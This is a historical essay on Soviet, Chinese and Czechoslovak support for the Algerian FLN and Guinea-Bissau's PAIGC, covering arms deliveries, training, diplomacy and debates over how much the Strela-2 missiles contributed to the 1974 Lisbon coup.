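The Soviet Union was more cautious than China when a GPRA minister called on both countries' ambassadors in Cairo on 24 August 1960. He described the meetings in *Letter to the GPRA Prime Minister, 'Mission Summary'* (1960). The Chinese ambassador discussed cargo inspections, customs duties, a 15 per cent reduction on the invoices and whether the goods were for the Tunisian or the Moroccan frontier. The Soviet ambassador said Moscow had no reliable way to deliver the equipment it had promised, so the Algerians would have to collect it themselves. The ambassador offered supplies from the Soviet Red Cross and trade unions, training for 120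 workers and places in children's camps for 15 orphans. The minister concluded that Moscow did not want to accept any international responsibility.

Soviet support for Algeria's nationalists became more open in 1960. In May, a summit in Paris collapsed over American spy flights, and de Gaulle sided with President Eisenhower. Khrushchev then publicly condemned the French war. That October, while attending the United Nations, he received Belkacem Krim, foreign minister of the nationalists' provisional government (GPRA), at a Soviet estate on Long Island. He granted the GPRA de facto recognition, treating it as a government in practice but not yet in law. According to the GPRA's *Development of Relations with Socialist Countries since March 19, 1961* (1961), the Soviets then sent arms to Algeria's frontiers with Tunisia and Morocco, provided cash and offered to train pilots. Moscow gave full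 legal recognition in March 1962, after France itself had signed an agreement with the Algerians.

Czechoslovakia had also hesitated, because it acted as a go-between with France and the West. It had sold the FLN arms for cash but would not let the group open an office. But by March 1961 it had promised 8,000 rifles, 200,000 grenades and more than 100 artillery pieces.

Time magazine reported in 1960 that Khrushchev had acted more from fear that China would outdo him than from devotion to the rebels. The dates suggest that his quarrel with de Gaulle mattered at least as much. China had been openly helping the GPRA for well over a year before the Paris summit failed, yet Khrushchev had kept courting France until then. Krim tried to use China's example against Moscow. In Beijing that May, he said he would have loved to see the Soviet Union take positions as firm as China's. Mao defended the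 Soviet Union, saying it did not want to push France toward the United States.

### Where the weapons and money came from

There are no reliable figures for the share of the movement's arms that came from each source. Bouzid (1996) compiled the fullest account, *Summary of Armament during the 1954 Revolution*, with other veterans of the supply service, but without archives or precise statistics. Some of its numbers cannot be right, such as a total of 20,000 tons of goods that includes 150,000 tons from Tunisian ports. The account is more useful for the order in which suppliers became important.

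| Source | Weapons | Money |
|---|---|---|
| The French army | Most of the weapons inside Algeria in 1955, taken by capture | None |
| Arab states | The main outside supply until about 1958, including some 1,900 rifles and light machine guns in one shipment from Egypt in November 1956 | The first large cash gift, from Saudi Arabia; $34 million that the Arab League voted in October 1958 but did not pay in full |
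| Communist states | Large Chinese deliveries from 1959; Soviet and Czechoslovak arms mainly from 1960–61 | Some Soviet cash in 1961; no reliable total |
| Algerian workers in France | Small quantities sent by sea | Regular dues, probably the largest steady income |

The Chinese deliveries were so large that the movement ran its truck convoys more often. By Bouzid's figures, the convoys made two round trips a month between Egypt and the Tunisian frontier in 1958 and six in 1959, when they were carrying 20,000 American guns from China, which the Chinese had probably captured in their civil war or in Korea. Even Turkey, a NATO member, gave some arms and ammunition.

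The FLN's funding is harder to trace. Its organization among Algerian workers in France covered its own expenses and sent the surplus to the leadership. Ali Haroun, who helped run that organization, later claimed that it supplied about 80 per cent of the provisional government's funds. He had reason to emphasize its role, and the provisional government's Arab income varied from year to year, but communist governments were clearly not paying for most of the war.

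Many of the communist weapons also arrived too late to reach the fighters inside Algeria. In 1957 France began building a barrier of electrified wire, minefields and radar-directed artillery along the Tunisian and Moroccan borders. Algerian sappers blew gaps in it, but the gaps were never safe enough for regular supply. Much of the Chinese and Soviet equipment therefore went to an army waiting outside the country. According to French estimates cited by Connelly, the FLN had over 23,000 regular troops inside Algeria in March 1958 and 13,300 in July 1959. By 1961 those who remained operated in groups of no more than twenty.

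### How the Algerians turned Western fear into pressure

Krim became foreign minister in January 1960 and made the threat of communist help the centre of GPRA diplomacy. The tactic had four steps:

1. Algerian ministers visited Beijing and Moscow and let Western governments hear about arms, instructors and possible Chinese volunteers.
2. American and British officials feared that communist powers would gain a foothold in North Africa, or that the fighting would grow into a wider war.
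3. Since they had little hold over the Algerians, they pressed France to offer terms.
4. France could then make concessions or quarrel with its allies, and either choice was costly, although its army was winning in the field.

In October 1960 the GPRA (1960) told its missions how to answer Western officials who were worried about Algeria's dealings with the communist states. The missions were to compare these dealings to the American and British alliance with Stalin against Hitler, and to add that a fairer Western policy was the best way to keep an oppressed people from "sliding toward the socialist camp". Some Americans accepted this reasoning. John F. Kennedy, then a senator, privately suggested to an Algerian representative that Chinese intervention would force Washington to change its policy.

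Krim tried the tactic most boldly that same autumn. On 24 October Abbas formally asked China for "volunteers", specifically ninety military instructors and advisers. On a visit to London, Crown Prince Hassan of Morocco told the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, that he could keep the Chinese out for only two months. Hassan and Krim had planned this together, and Krim wrote afterwards that Macmillan had "felt the pressure". The US National Security Council agreed that the NATO treaty would oblige the United States to act if communist regular troops entered Algeria.

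British diplomats urged de Gaulle to declare peaceful intentions before the UN debated Algeria. On 3 November France's ambassador in Washington passed on a warning that the United States would not defend the French position at the UN without such a declaration. The next day de Gaulle said on radio and television that an Algerian republic would exist one day. On 15 November the Americans asked for a timetable, and a day later the French government announced a referendum on self-determination.

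Connelly accepts that the order of events, though striking, cannot prove that American pressure caused the announcements. The warning of 3 November came too late to explain a speech delivered the next day, although the British had pressed de Gaulle earlier. Better evidence comes from a draft reply to the Americans, in which the French foreign minister, Maurice Couve de Murville, recalled that France had always intended to wait until the UN debate was over, then crossed this out. De Gaulle had evidently moved sooner than his government had planned, and his minister did not want to draw attention to it.

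### Connelly's thesis and its rivals

Connelly argues that the Algerians won mainly through diplomacy. Although the French army could defeat their units, it could not stop their delegates from speaking at the UN or winning recognition from other governments. De Gaulle's government used more and more of its influence to try to contain them. In 1959 it considered trade concessions to Ireland on whiskey and lamb, and backed Austrian and Filipino candidates for UN posts, in the hope of winning a few votes. That March it withdrew its Mediterranean fleet from NATO command, partly because the United States had abstained on an Algerian resolution. De Gaulle told a colleague that the war undermined France's position in the world and that France could do nothing until it was rid of the war.

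An assessment of the FLN's diplomacy depends heavily on why de Gaulle gave his speech of 16 September 1959, in which he first accepted that Algerians might choose independence. He gave it as the UN's annual session opened, after a cabinet meeting where ministers repeatedly discussed the coming debate on Algeria. He had privately told officers in Algeria that he hoped to defuse that debate. His biographer Jean Lacouture thought the debate added urgency but insisted that de Gaulle would never decide a question of national interest to please the Americans. Connelly replies that pleasing them was in the national interest if, as French leaders believed, hope of a diplomatic victory kept the FLN fighting.

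French domestic politics offer another explanation for France's withdrawal, one that does not depend on Algerian diplomacy in Beijing. In 1959 the prime minister, Michel Debré, told his ambassadors that France could not sustain the war forever, given public opinion and the shrinking yearly intake of conscripts. Three-quarters of voters in mainland France approved self-determination in January 1961. The war was also endangering the French state. Settlers put up barricades in Algiers in January 1960 and killed 14 gendarmes, and in April 1961 four generals seized the city in an attempted coup.

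But foreign pressure could also strengthen domestic opposition to withdrawal. In February 1958 French aircraft bombed a Tunisian village that the FLN used as a base. The United States offered mediation and used France's need for loans to push for a settlement. The French government accepted the mediation, and the National Assembly brought it down. In May a settlers' revolt returned de Gaulle to power, and many of those who took part expected him to keep Algeria French.

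The cost of Algeria also strengthened the case for leaving. In April 1961 de Gaulle said publicly that Algeria cost France more than it brought in. France kept about half a million troops there, and in 1958 he had promised 400,000 jobs and new housing for a million Muslims within five years. But France's financial recovery weakens the argument that American financial pressure drove it out. By 1959 de Gaulle's government had cut spending and devalued the franc, so it no longer needed foreign loans as its predecessors had. Washington's financial leverage was therefore strongest before 1959, while de Gaulle made his main concessions after that. The Americans could still offer votes at the UN and cooperation in NATO, which he wanted but could do without.

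De Gaulle also had his own reasons to leave Algeria. He asked how France could absorb ten million Muslims who would soon be twenty million, and he wanted France to have an army with nuclear weapons and a leading role in Europe. He might have left for these reasons alone, but he first tried several arrangements short of full independence and gave up each one as the UN votes and the talks went against him. Diplomatic pressure explains the timing of his concessions better than it explains his willingness to make them.

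It is also uncertain how much of the pressure came from fear of communism. In December 1958 the United States abstained on a UN resolution supporting Algerian independence, around the time the Algerian delegation reached Beijing. GPRA leaders concluded that the visit had worked, but Connelly's evidence suggests that Eisenhower chiefly wanted to avoid offending Asian and African opinion. In August 1959 he rejected his military chiefs' proposal to back France because he thought it would make the United States look like a colonial power. Still, he cared about that opinion partly because the Soviet Union was competing for it, so the rivalry helped the Algerians even when they were not threatening to turn to Moscow.

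When de Gaulle toured Algeria in December 1960, thousands of Muslims marched in Algiers and Oran with homemade flags, shouting support for the GPRA. The violence killed 112 Muslims and 8 Europeans. The size of the response surprised even the GPRA, and French officials could no longer plausibly describe the FLN as a small group that depended on foreign help. Days later the UN General Assembly voted 63 to 8 for guarantees of self-determination and for keeping Algeria's territory whole, but a call for an internationally supervised referendum failed by one vote.

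The GPRA kept dealing with both sides as peace talks approached. In April 1961 its armaments minister, Abdelhafid Boussouf, met the Chinese ambassador to discuss weapons, soon after seeing the American ambassador in Tunis. According to the *Notes of Meeting between Boussouf, Benaouda, and Belhocine and the Chinese Ambassador* (1961), he told the Chinese ambassador that Washington wanted a compromise that would keep communists out. The Chinese ambassador advised him to negotiate and fight at the same time.

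In the Evian agreement of March 1962, France gave up its plan to separate the oil-rich Sahara from the rest of Algeria. In return, the Algerians let France keep the naval base at Mers el-Kébir for fifteen years and its nuclear test sites for five, and accepted French economic aid. China and the Soviet Union had supplied much of the new state's army, but neither obtained a base.

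## What did Soviet weapons change in Guinea-Bissau?

Communist weapons reached the fighters in Guinea-Bissau, a marshy colony about a third the size of Portugal. Portugal had no border barrier there like the French one that kept much of the Chinese and Soviet equipment out of Algeria. From 1963, Amílcar Cabral's PAIGC used these weapons to hold much of the countryside against a far larger army. In the spring of 1973, Soviet anti-aircraft missiles brought down five Portuguese aircraft in two weeks. Portuguese troops still held the capital and the main towns when officers in Lisbon overthrew the government in April 1974. Historians disagree about how much the missiles contributed to the coup.

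### How a request became a shipment

Cabral's official host in Moscow was the Soviet Afro-Asian Solidarity Committee, founded in 1956. It was nominally non-governmental, so the Soviet state could receive rebels without formally dealing with them. The committee looked after visitors and debated policy, but the International Department decided what to recommend to the party's Central Committee. The department also handed out cash from a fund described as aid to left-wing workers' organizations.

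In Moscow, Petr Evsiukov dealt with the Portuguese colonies from 1961. He got the job because he spoke Portuguese, a rare skill there, and learned about Africa afterwards. He met the leaders of the anticolonial movements, read reports from embassies and intelligence services, and processed requests for help. The GRU, the Soviet military intelligence agency, reviewed the lists of weapons.

In his memoirs, which Telepneva cites, Evsiukov described how the defence minister, Marshal Andrei Grechko, turned down Cabral's request for heavy weapons. The head of the GRU, Petr Ivashutin, thought Cabral should have them, so he and Evsiukov arranged for Cabral and his wife to meet Grechko at a state reception. Grechko was in a good mood and promised to approve the request. Evsiukov gave no date, and the story flatters him, but it shows how much an official below the top could do for a leader he liked.

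In December 1961, the month President Sékou Touré expelled the Soviet ambassador, the Guinean authorities held up a shipment of Czechoslovak arms for the PAIGC. Cabral could not begin an armed campaign without it. He spent much of the next year looking for another route and found one through Morocco. One load that came that way contained 32 machine guns, 100 pistols, grenades and ammunition.

Czechoslovakia's security service, the StB, grew impatient during the delay. In October 1962 its officer in Conakry, the Guinean capital, urged Cabral to start sabotage to capture Portuguese weapons and keep ahead of rival movements. Cabral replied that sabotage would only bring Portuguese reinforcements. The StB later helped plan an attack by 150 men on the post at Bedanda, but it never took place.

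The war began without the StB's help. On 23 January 1963 local fighters attacked the garrison at Tite, in the south. One of them, Dauda Bangura, told Telepneva that they had acted on their own initiative and that Cabral approved the war afterwards. The historian Julião Soares Sousa reached the same conclusion from Cabral's letters.

Even a few machine guns helped the PAIGC recruit. Sae Breia Na Nhakpba, who joined at about twenty, received one at the end of 1962 and carried it from village to village to show that the movement could fight. Not everyone joined willingly, and some young people joined to protect their families from the guerrillas.

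By the end of 1963, Portugal's defence minister admitted that the PAIGC controlled a significant part of the colony. In early 1964, Portugal sent 3,000 ground troops with air support to retake the rice-growing island of Como, and eventually withdrew them.

The guns also gave local commanders power over civilians. Some commanders accused their rivals of witchcraft and had them attacked or killed, and some guerrillas abducted women and girls. In February 1964 Cabral summoned the commanders to a congress at Cassaca. Those who refused to come went to prison, and some were reportedly executed. The congress put the guerrillas under a war council and created a regular army, usually called by its Portuguese initials, FARP. In May Cabral wrote to Khrushchev asking for equipment and large-scale training for the new army.

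### Training at Perevalnoe

The first 25 recruits went to Leningrad that June for a six-month course. After Khrushchev's fall in October, the new Soviet leaders approved a much larger centre at Perevalnoe in Crimea. It opened in 1965 and could house several hundred men at a time. To keep the recruits' presence secret, the Soviet authorities flew them in with several stops on the way and drove them to the camp in a bus with drawn curtains.

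The movements chose whether each man would specialise in artillery, explosives or anti-aircraft defence. The instructors, many of them veterans of the Second World War, ran the training centre like any Soviet military school. When Moscow offered the PAIGC a new weapon, a group of PAIGC soldiers first went to the Soviet Union to learn to use it.

Recruits also studied Marxism-Leninism and the history of slavery and colonialism, visited model farms and watched war films. Iurii Gorbunov, who taught politics at Perevalnoe from 1966, believed the course turned "shy and illiterate people" into convinced fighters. Telepneva's interviews suggest a smaller effect. Many recruits had already taken political lessons in the PAIGC's schools. Sae Breia said learning about slavery in Leningrad made him angrier at the Portuguese, but João Pereira Silva, who arrived at Perevalnoe in 1971, noticed the hierarchies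 in Soviet society. Most veterans valued the military skills, and thirty Cape Verdeans who studied advanced weapons near Moscow in 1968 skipped the compulsory politics classes.

By 1973 almost 2,000 of the PAIGC's soldiers had trained in the Soviet Union. Telepneva puts this at 40 per cent of the PAIGC's army, FARP, which implies a total of about 5,000 soldiers. Czechoslovakia concentrated on security work. From 1963 its instructors taught PAIGC members to recruit agents, tap telephones and interrogate suspects, and one of their graduates, Otto Schacht, became the movement's head of security.

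### What the aid cost, and what it bought

Telepneva calculates that the PAIGC received about 25.5 million roubles' worth of Soviet military aid between 1961 and 1974, and $50,000 to $100,000 a year in cash. The PAIGC valued all the Soviet aid it received before independence at $30 million. The two totals are close at the official exchange rate, but that rate is a poor guide to what the weapons cost to make.

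Czechoslovakia allocated $1.85 million worth of arms in 1965, about as much as the Soviet Union gave in an average year. But Czechoslovakia increasingly wanted to sell its weapons rather than give them away, and the Soviet Union became the main supplier.

Cuba sent military advisers, uniforms, vehicles and sugar after Cabral visited Havana in January 1966. The PAIGC sold surplus Cuban sugar and Soviet diesel in Guinea to raise cash. Sweden began sending food, clothing and medicine after Cabral met the Social Democratic leader Olof Palme in 1968, so the movement depended less on communist governments for civilian goods than for arms.

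The Soviet weapons became more powerful in stages.

| Weapon | In use from | What it added | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy machine guns | Mid-1960s | Fire against low-flying aircraft | Pilots could spot the guns and bomb them |
| Heavy mortars | About 1968 | Shelling of forts from a distance | Heavy to carry through swamp and forest |
| Grad-P, a portable 122 mm rocket launcher | 1969 | Similar firepower from a lighter weapon | No protection against aircraft |
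| Strela-2, a shoulder-fired heat-seeking missile | March 1973 | A good chance of hitting aircraft at low altitude | Aircraft could fly above its range |

Soviet engineers developed the Grad-P for North Vietnam, so it could withstand a humid climate. One man could operate it. But until 1973 the PAIGC had no effective defence against aircraft. *A participação da Força Aérea Portuguesa nas guerras em África (1961-1974)* (Costa 2013), a thesis on the Portuguese air force in Africa, counts 18 aircraft hit by ground fire in 1966 and 15 in 1967. No crew members died. In July 1968 gunners shot down a Fiat G-91, the air force's main attack jet, but its pilot escaped by parachute.

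Portugal also depended on foreign suppliers. In October 1964 American pressure forced it to withdraw its eight F-86 fighters from Guinea-Bissau. It replaced them with Fiats bought from West Germany, but these took about eighteen months to enter service. Until then, the air force supported its troops with the T-6, a slower propeller aircraft with less firepower. Costa thinks this weaker air support helped the guerrillas strengthen their hold on the south. The PAIGC therefore benefited from American restrictions on Portugal as well as from Soviet arms.

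### Cabral and his advisers disagree

Cabral wanted to wear the Portuguese down with ambushes and shelling while he won recognition abroad. His foreign advisers wanted FARP to mass its soldiers and destroy forts. Cabral and the advisers argued most about Madina do Boé, a fort near the border with Guinea that blocked the way into the east. Most Fula in the east distrusted the PAIGC, and many served in the Portuguese army. Most of the local population had moved to villages under Portuguese protection, so the guerrillas could not count on them for food or shelter.

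FARP's attack on the fort on 11 November 1966 failed, with many casualties. A mortar shell killed Domingos Ramos, the commander of the eastern front and a close friend of Cabral's. Soviet and Czechoslovak officials discussed the war that month and complained that the PAIGC's operations looked like a "war game". They wanted the movement to adopt a proper plan worked out with the Cubans.

After the defeat, Cabral told the StB in February 1967 that he would plan operations in the east more carefully. He also objected to Cuban advice to mount several large operations, including an attack on the capital, Bissau, because he thought heavy losses would demoralize his supporters.

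In March, František Polda, the StB's military adviser in Conakry, told Cabral that FARP needed larger units to take forts and win the war. Cabral answered that his commanders lacked the training. They argued again in February 1968, when Cabral said he could not risk a mass attack without protection from air raids. Polda replied that history would judge Cabral a great political strategist but a "poor military commander". Prague recalled Polda that year, though it is unclear whether the argument contributed to the decision.

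FARP occupied Madina do Boé in February 1969, after months of mortar fire. The Portuguese were by then abandoning some of their more exposed posts, so the occupation is weaker evidence that either strategy worked than it first appears.

Soviet officials had doubts as well. In August 1969 Aleksandr Predvechnov, probably a GRU officer, wrote that the PAIGC's liberated areas were mostly swamps and forests of little importance. He thought Cabral relied too much on new weapons to raise morale, and wanted him to destroy some garrisons. But when the Cubans renewed their criticism in December 1971, the Soviet ambassador in Guinea, Anatolii Ratanov, defended Cabral. He did so again in May 1972, after Fidel Castro stopped in Conakry and suggested that Guinean troops join the war. Cabral had always feared that Touré would try to take over his movement.

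None of these advisers could make Cabral obey. The Cubans accepted that he made the final decisions, and he kept receiving Soviet weapons even though he rejected much of the advice that came with them.

His caution made military sense. He had about 5,000 soldiers against an army that reached 40,000, including up to 10,000 African troops, and he could not have replaced the losses from several failed assaults. But his critics were right that the war had stalled. General António de Spínola, who took command of the Portuguese forces in 1968, used the time to build schools and hospitals, lend money to farmers and win over local chiefs.

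Spínola also tried to end the war by force. On 22 November 1970 about 400 men landed at Conakry to free Portuguese prisoners, capture Cabral and overthrow Touré. They freed the prisoners but found neither man. A Soviet warship arrived the next day with a battalion of marines, and Touré asked the Soviet navy to keep ships nearby. By protecting Touré, the Soviet Union also protected the PAIGC's headquarters and supply route.

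### Cabral's murder and the arrival of the missiles

Cabral learned about the Strela-2 from press reports on the Vietnam War. On 9 May 1972 he told Ratanov that it could break Portugal's power in the air, and by November Moscow had agreed to supply it. Twenty-four men under Manuel dos Santos took a three-month course in the Soviet Union.

Cabral was killed before the PAIGC used the missiles. On 20 January 1973 members of his own movement stopped his car in Conakry, and Inocêncio Kani, a naval commander who had trained in the Soviet Union, shot him. Another attacker, Mamadou Ndjai, was temporarily in charge of security at the PAIGC's headquarters. Most historians believe that the Portuguese secret police were behind the plot and exploited mainland members' resentment of Cape Verdeans in the leadership.

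The conspirators also seized Cabral's deputy, Aristides Pereira, and took him out to sea. Touré asked Ratanov for help. Without waiting for permission from Moscow, the ambassador persuaded the captain of a Soviet warship to chase the boat, and the warship's crew rescued Pereira.

Soviet generals feared that Guinea or Cuba would now try to control the PAIGC, and recommended more aid to restore its confidence. Soviet military assistance almost doubled, to 3.8 million roubles in 1973. The new leaders removed Cabral's limits on ammunition use and prepared larger attacks.

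The date the first missiles arrived is uncertain. Costa says they were available by the end of 1972 and that Cabral held them back because he feared Portugal would escalate the war. Matos and Hurley, in *A arma que mudou a guerra* ("The Weapon That Changed the War"), think the missiles arrived after Cabral's death. They cite the recollections of his half-brother Luís and an American examination of fragments from one missile, which found that it was made in February 1973. That date applies only to one missile, so others could have arrived earlier.

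### Did the missiles turn the war?

The first known missile flew between two Fiat jets on 20 March 1973. Five days later another shot down a Fiat near Guileje, in the south. The pilot, Miguel Pessoa, ejected, and rescuers found him the next day. On 28 March a missile killed Lieutenant Colonel Almeida Brito, a senior air force commander. On 6 April the air force lost three propeller aircraft and their pilots. The four pilots killed in these two weeks were about a tenth of the pilots in the colony.

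Matos and Hurley use the Portuguese air force's situation reports to show that flying fell by 57 per cent in the second week of April and returned to its early-April level by the end of the month. Telepneva writes that the Portuguese cancelled all air operations after Brito's death, but any such halt was brief.

The air force recovered by changing how it flew. Its commanders introduced these rules in mid-April, before American technicians had identified the missile:

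- Fiats could attack only in a dive, starting at about 10,000 feet and pulling out at about 3,000.
- T-6s stopped attacking ground targets.
- The DO-27, a light aircraft, stopped flying reconnaissance and acting as an airborne command post, and carried fewer passengers and supplies.
- Transport planes took smaller loads so that they could climb faster over guarded airfields.
- Helicopters flew low and in pairs, with one armed to protect the other.

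Pilots also varied their routes and climbed or descended in spirals over airfields. In May the American technicians examined missile fragments in Lisbon and gave the Portuguese a technical manual. They found that the PAIGC had an improved version of the Strela-2, which no Western force had yet seen in combat.

The new tactics sharply reduced the danger to each aircraft. Costa lists eight missile attacks in Guinea-Bissau up to 6 April 1973, which destroyed five aircraft, and 22 more before the Lisbon coup, which destroyed one. The list omits several early misses that Costa describes elsewhere, so it overstates the missiles' early accuracy, but the drop was still large.

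| | Before the missiles | After the missiles |
|---|---|---|
| Aircraft lost to missiles | None | Five in March and April 1973, one in January 1974 |
| Attack missions | March 1973 level | Lower from April to July, apart from a peak in May; above the March level from August |
| Transport missions | March 1973 level | Clearly lower until September; still below the March level in December |
| Flying hours in the year | 32,698 in 1972 | 29,420 in 1973 |

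Costa doubts that the missiles explain the drop in flying hours. He thinks the more likely cause is that the air force had fewer aircraft and pilots. This is a weak distinction, because missiles had destroyed the lost aircraft and killed four of the pilots. He also gives the drop as 5 per cent in his text, but the hours he lists show a drop of 10 per cent.

A Portuguese study of air operations in *Airpower in 20th Century* rejects the common claim that the Strela-2 missile ended the war sooner. It says the losses were a severe psychological shock, but new tactics soon reduced the effects. Telepneva argues that the missiles cost Portugal its military advantage and brought the war to a tipping point. Pedro Pires, a PAIGC commander, called the Strela-2 the "fatal weapon".

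The air force's attack missions support the Portuguese study, since its bombers flew more from August than they had before the missiles came. But attacks had been a minor part of the air force's work. Around 1970 it flew about 30 sorties a day with some 35 pilots, according to *Airpower in 20th Century*, and transport and medical evacuation made up 64 per cent of its missions in a typical year. Many garrisons had no safe road and relied on aircraft to bring food and ammunition and evacuate their wounded. The missiles therefore did more lasting damage to supply than to bombing. Pilots who had to start their dives at 10,000 feet would also have found it harder to see guerrillas under trees.

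The PAIGC took advantage of this in May, when it attacked the border posts of Guidage, Guileje and Gadamael in force. The air force flew many attack and evacuation missions that month but could not evacuate the wounded from the posts under heaviest attack. The missiles were only part of the problem, because mortar and rifle fire also kept helicopters from landing there. The garrison at Guileje withdrew, and the PAIGC occupied the post. These were the large attacks that Polda and the Cubans had wanted, but FARP made them with the anti-aircraft protection Cabral had insisted on.

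On 22 May Spínola warned Lisbon that he needed reinforcements to prevent a collapse. Commanders who met in Bissau on 8 June favoured pulling back from the border to save the garrisons there and gain time for a political settlement. They also feared that the PAIGC would soon have aircraft, and by the autumn newspapers were reporting that its men were learning to fly MiG fighters in the Soviet Union. The Portuguese commanders' pessimism is the best evidence for Telepneva's view. The missiles and ground attacks together convinced many of the defenders that a longer war would favour the PAIGC, although the missiles had not made the Portuguese position hopeless.

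The PAIGC also gained politically. On 24 September 1973 it declared Guinea-Bissau independent at Madina do Boé. More than forty states soon recognized the new republic, and in November the UN General Assembly welcomed its independence.

### From Bissau to the Lisbon coup

In 1972 Spínola used Senegal's president, Léopold Senghor, as an intermediary to explore a gradual move to independence over ten years. Portugal's prime minister, Marcelo Caetano, stopped the talks. He told Spínola that an honourable military defeat in Guinea would be better than a negotiated settlement, which would set a precedent for Angola and Mozambique.

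Lisbon could not send what Spínola asked for in 1973, and he asked to be replaced. His successor, General José Bettencourt Rodrigues, received some troops, old anti-aircraft guns and a patrol ship. Caetano's government was planning a much larger rearmament, and on 8 March 1974 South Africa agreed to lend it 150 million rand (over $200 million at the time) for weapons that were to include French Mirage fighters and anti-aircraft systems. The loan was for all of Portugal's forces, but it was about seven times the total Soviet aid to the PAIGC, by the movement's own estimate.

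That month a Portuguese diplomat secretly met a PAIGC delegation in London. Telepneva believes Caetano was looking for a way out of the war. Matos and Hurley think he was stalling until the new weapons arrived, and his government's efforts to buy them make their view more likely. The talks were due to resume in May.

On 25 April the Armed Forces Movement, made up mainly of junior officers, overthrew Caetano. Many of them had served in Guinea-Bissau, where they had seen that the government would neither negotiate nor provide the means to win. Spínola had helped make their case respectable by publishing *Portugal and the Future* in February, which argued that the colonial wars needed a political solution. Caetano dismissed him in March for refusing to support government policy publicly.

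Soviet weapons were one of several causes of the coup. The officers had first organized over new rules on promotion and privileges. They had also been sent to wars in three colonies for years, and some wanted democracy in Portugal. The war in Guinea-Bissau was going worst, so it probably did more than the others to persuade them that Portugal could not win. But no one can say whether they would have acted in 1974 if the PAIGC had never received its missiles. The coup also opened the way to independence in Angola, where Portugal had the advantage that spring.

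Soviet arms had a clearer effect on how Guinea-Bissau then gained independence. By 1974 the PAIGC had an army, a declared state and no serious rival, so Portugal had only one group to negotiate with. Spínola, now the Portuguese president, wanted a referendum first, and the talks broke down in June. The officers' movement overruled him in July, and Portugal recognized Guinea-Bissau's independence on 10 September. Cape Verde, where the PAIGC had never fought, became independent in July 1975.

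## How did China compete with the Soviet Union, and did liberation movements gain from it?

Dauda Bangura, who took part in the attack at Tite that began the war in Guinea-Bissau, went to China for training in 1960. According to Telepneva, the first men the PAIGC sent into the south of the colony to win over villagers had also trained there. By 1967 relations between the PAIGC and Beijing had broken down because Cabral would not give up his ties with Moscow. Other movements came under similar pressure after the Sino-Soviet split, the break between the two countries' communist parties that became open in the early 1960s. One movement in Mozambique managed to take help from both China and the Soviet Union, but in Zimbabwe each country armed a different movement, and the two movements' armies sometimes fought each other.

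### The charge against Moscow

Chinese leaders disliked peaceful coexistence from the time Khrushchev announced it in 1956. They argued that a Soviet government anxious to avoid war with the United States would abandon colonial revolts that threatened its relations with Washington. In October 1963 the Chinese party's main newspaper and its theoretical journal published *Apologists of Neo-Colonialism*, which supported the charge with examples. Khrushchev had treated the Algerian war as a French internal matter for years, and in July 1960 the Soviet delegate had voted to send UN troops to the Congo, where they failed to protect Lumumba.

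The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 was even more useful to Beijing. Khrushchev withdrew Soviet nuclear missiles from Cuba under American pressure, without consulting Castro. Chinese propaganda portrayed Cuba as a small country, ready to risk destruction for socialism, that cowards in the Kremlin had betrayed.

These examples had some force, but China was cautious too. In December 1962 Khrushchev pointed out that it tolerated two European colonies on its own coast, British Hong Kong and Portuguese Macao. The Chinese army could easily have taken either, but Beijing left them alone, partly because trade through Hong Kong earned it foreign currency.

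### Two programmes for revolution

The historian Jeremy Friedman argues in *Shadow Cold War* (2015) that the two parties also disagreed about the purpose of revolution. He describes the Soviet programme as mainly anti-capitalist and the Chinese one as mainly anti-imperialist.

| | Soviet programme | Chinese programme |
|---|---|---|
| Main problem | Inequality within countries | Inequality between countries |
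| Main task after independence | Build a socialist economy | Remove foreign influence |
| Economic advice | Heavy industry and collective farms, with some foreign investment | Light industry, farming and small private trade, without foreign companies |
| Policy towards the West | Compete without war | Unite Asia, Africa and Latin America against it |

The Chinese programme suited nationalists who cared more about foreign domination than about class. It was also awkward for the Soviet Union, which, as a largely European industrial power, could look like one of the rich countries. Chinese officials encouraged this view and appealed to Africans and Asians as fellow non-white peoples. Soviet officials responded by advertising the development of their Central Asian republics. Friedman argues that Chinese competition eventually drove Moscow to support armed struggles it would otherwise have treated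 more cautiously.

Reviewers have questioned several parts of Friedman's account. Loefflad (2019), in *Two Revolutions, One International Legal Order*, accepts that many people at the time saw the quarrel in these terms. But he thinks Friedman needs a theory of why it took this form, because Marxists had long regarded capitalism and imperialism as parts of one system. *The China Quarterly*'s review of *Shadow Cold War* (2016) praises the book but finds too little documentary evidence that ideology started the competition, rather than particular disputes such as Soviet support for India in its 1959 border conflict with China. The newsletter chinabooksreview, in *Notebook*, complains that Friedman seldom shows what either country did with its influence, apart from spiting the other.

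Friedman's distinction describes the two parties' arguments better than their aid. Soviet advisers in West Africa, for example, did not force farmers into collectives, and China's largest African project was a railway rather than light industry.

### Zhou Enlai's tour of Africa

China had much less to give than the Soviet Union, so it relied heavily on diplomacy. Premier Zhou Enlai toured ten African countries between December 1963 and February 1964 with a delegation of more than fifty people. BlackPast's *Zhou Enlai's African Safari (1963-1964)* describes this as the first visit to Africa by a high-ranking Chinese communist leader. One aim was to win diplomatic recognition, since many governments still treated the Nationalists on Taiwan as the government of China.

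Tunisia had no relations with Beijing and was not on the original itinerary for Zhou's Africa trip. According to Zhao (2014), *Zhou's visit to Africa had lasting effect*, China asked only to refuel Zhou's aircraft there, and the Tunisians suggested an official visit. At the banquet, President Habib Bourguiba criticized China's foreign policy, including its conduct in the border dispute with India, but Tunisia still established relations with China during the visit.

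In Ghana, Zhou announced eight principles for Chinese aid. The text, the Wilson Center's *The Chinese Government's Eight Principles for Economic Aid and Technical Assistance* (1964), includes these promises:

- China would lend at low interest or none, and give borrowers more time to repay if they needed it.
- It would attach no conditions and ask for no privileges.
- It would favour projects that cost little and produced results quickly.
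- It would replace equipment that did not meet the agreed standard.
- It would train local staff until they had fully mastered the technology.
- Its experts would live no better than local experts did.

The principles addressed real grievances among African governments, which had complained of slow projects, unsuitable machinery and patronizing specialists. Chinese officials had similar grievances. In 1960 Khrushchev had abruptly withdrawn more than a thousand Soviet specialists from China, leaving many projects unfinished. When Zhou later explained the principles to an Egyptian minister, Aziz Sedky, he contrasted China's experience with Egypt's experience of Soviet and Western aid.

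Zhou was less tactful in Somalia, his last stop, where he said that prospects for revolution were excellent throughout Africa. New presidents could reasonably wonder whether he meant revolution against them.

### Conferences and training camps

China and the Soviet Union also fought for control of the Cairo-based Afro-Asian People's Solidarity Organization (AAPSO). Its conferences brought together delegates from communist countries, new states and liberation movements. These meetings could help a movement establish itself as the representative of its colony, though they could not supply an army.

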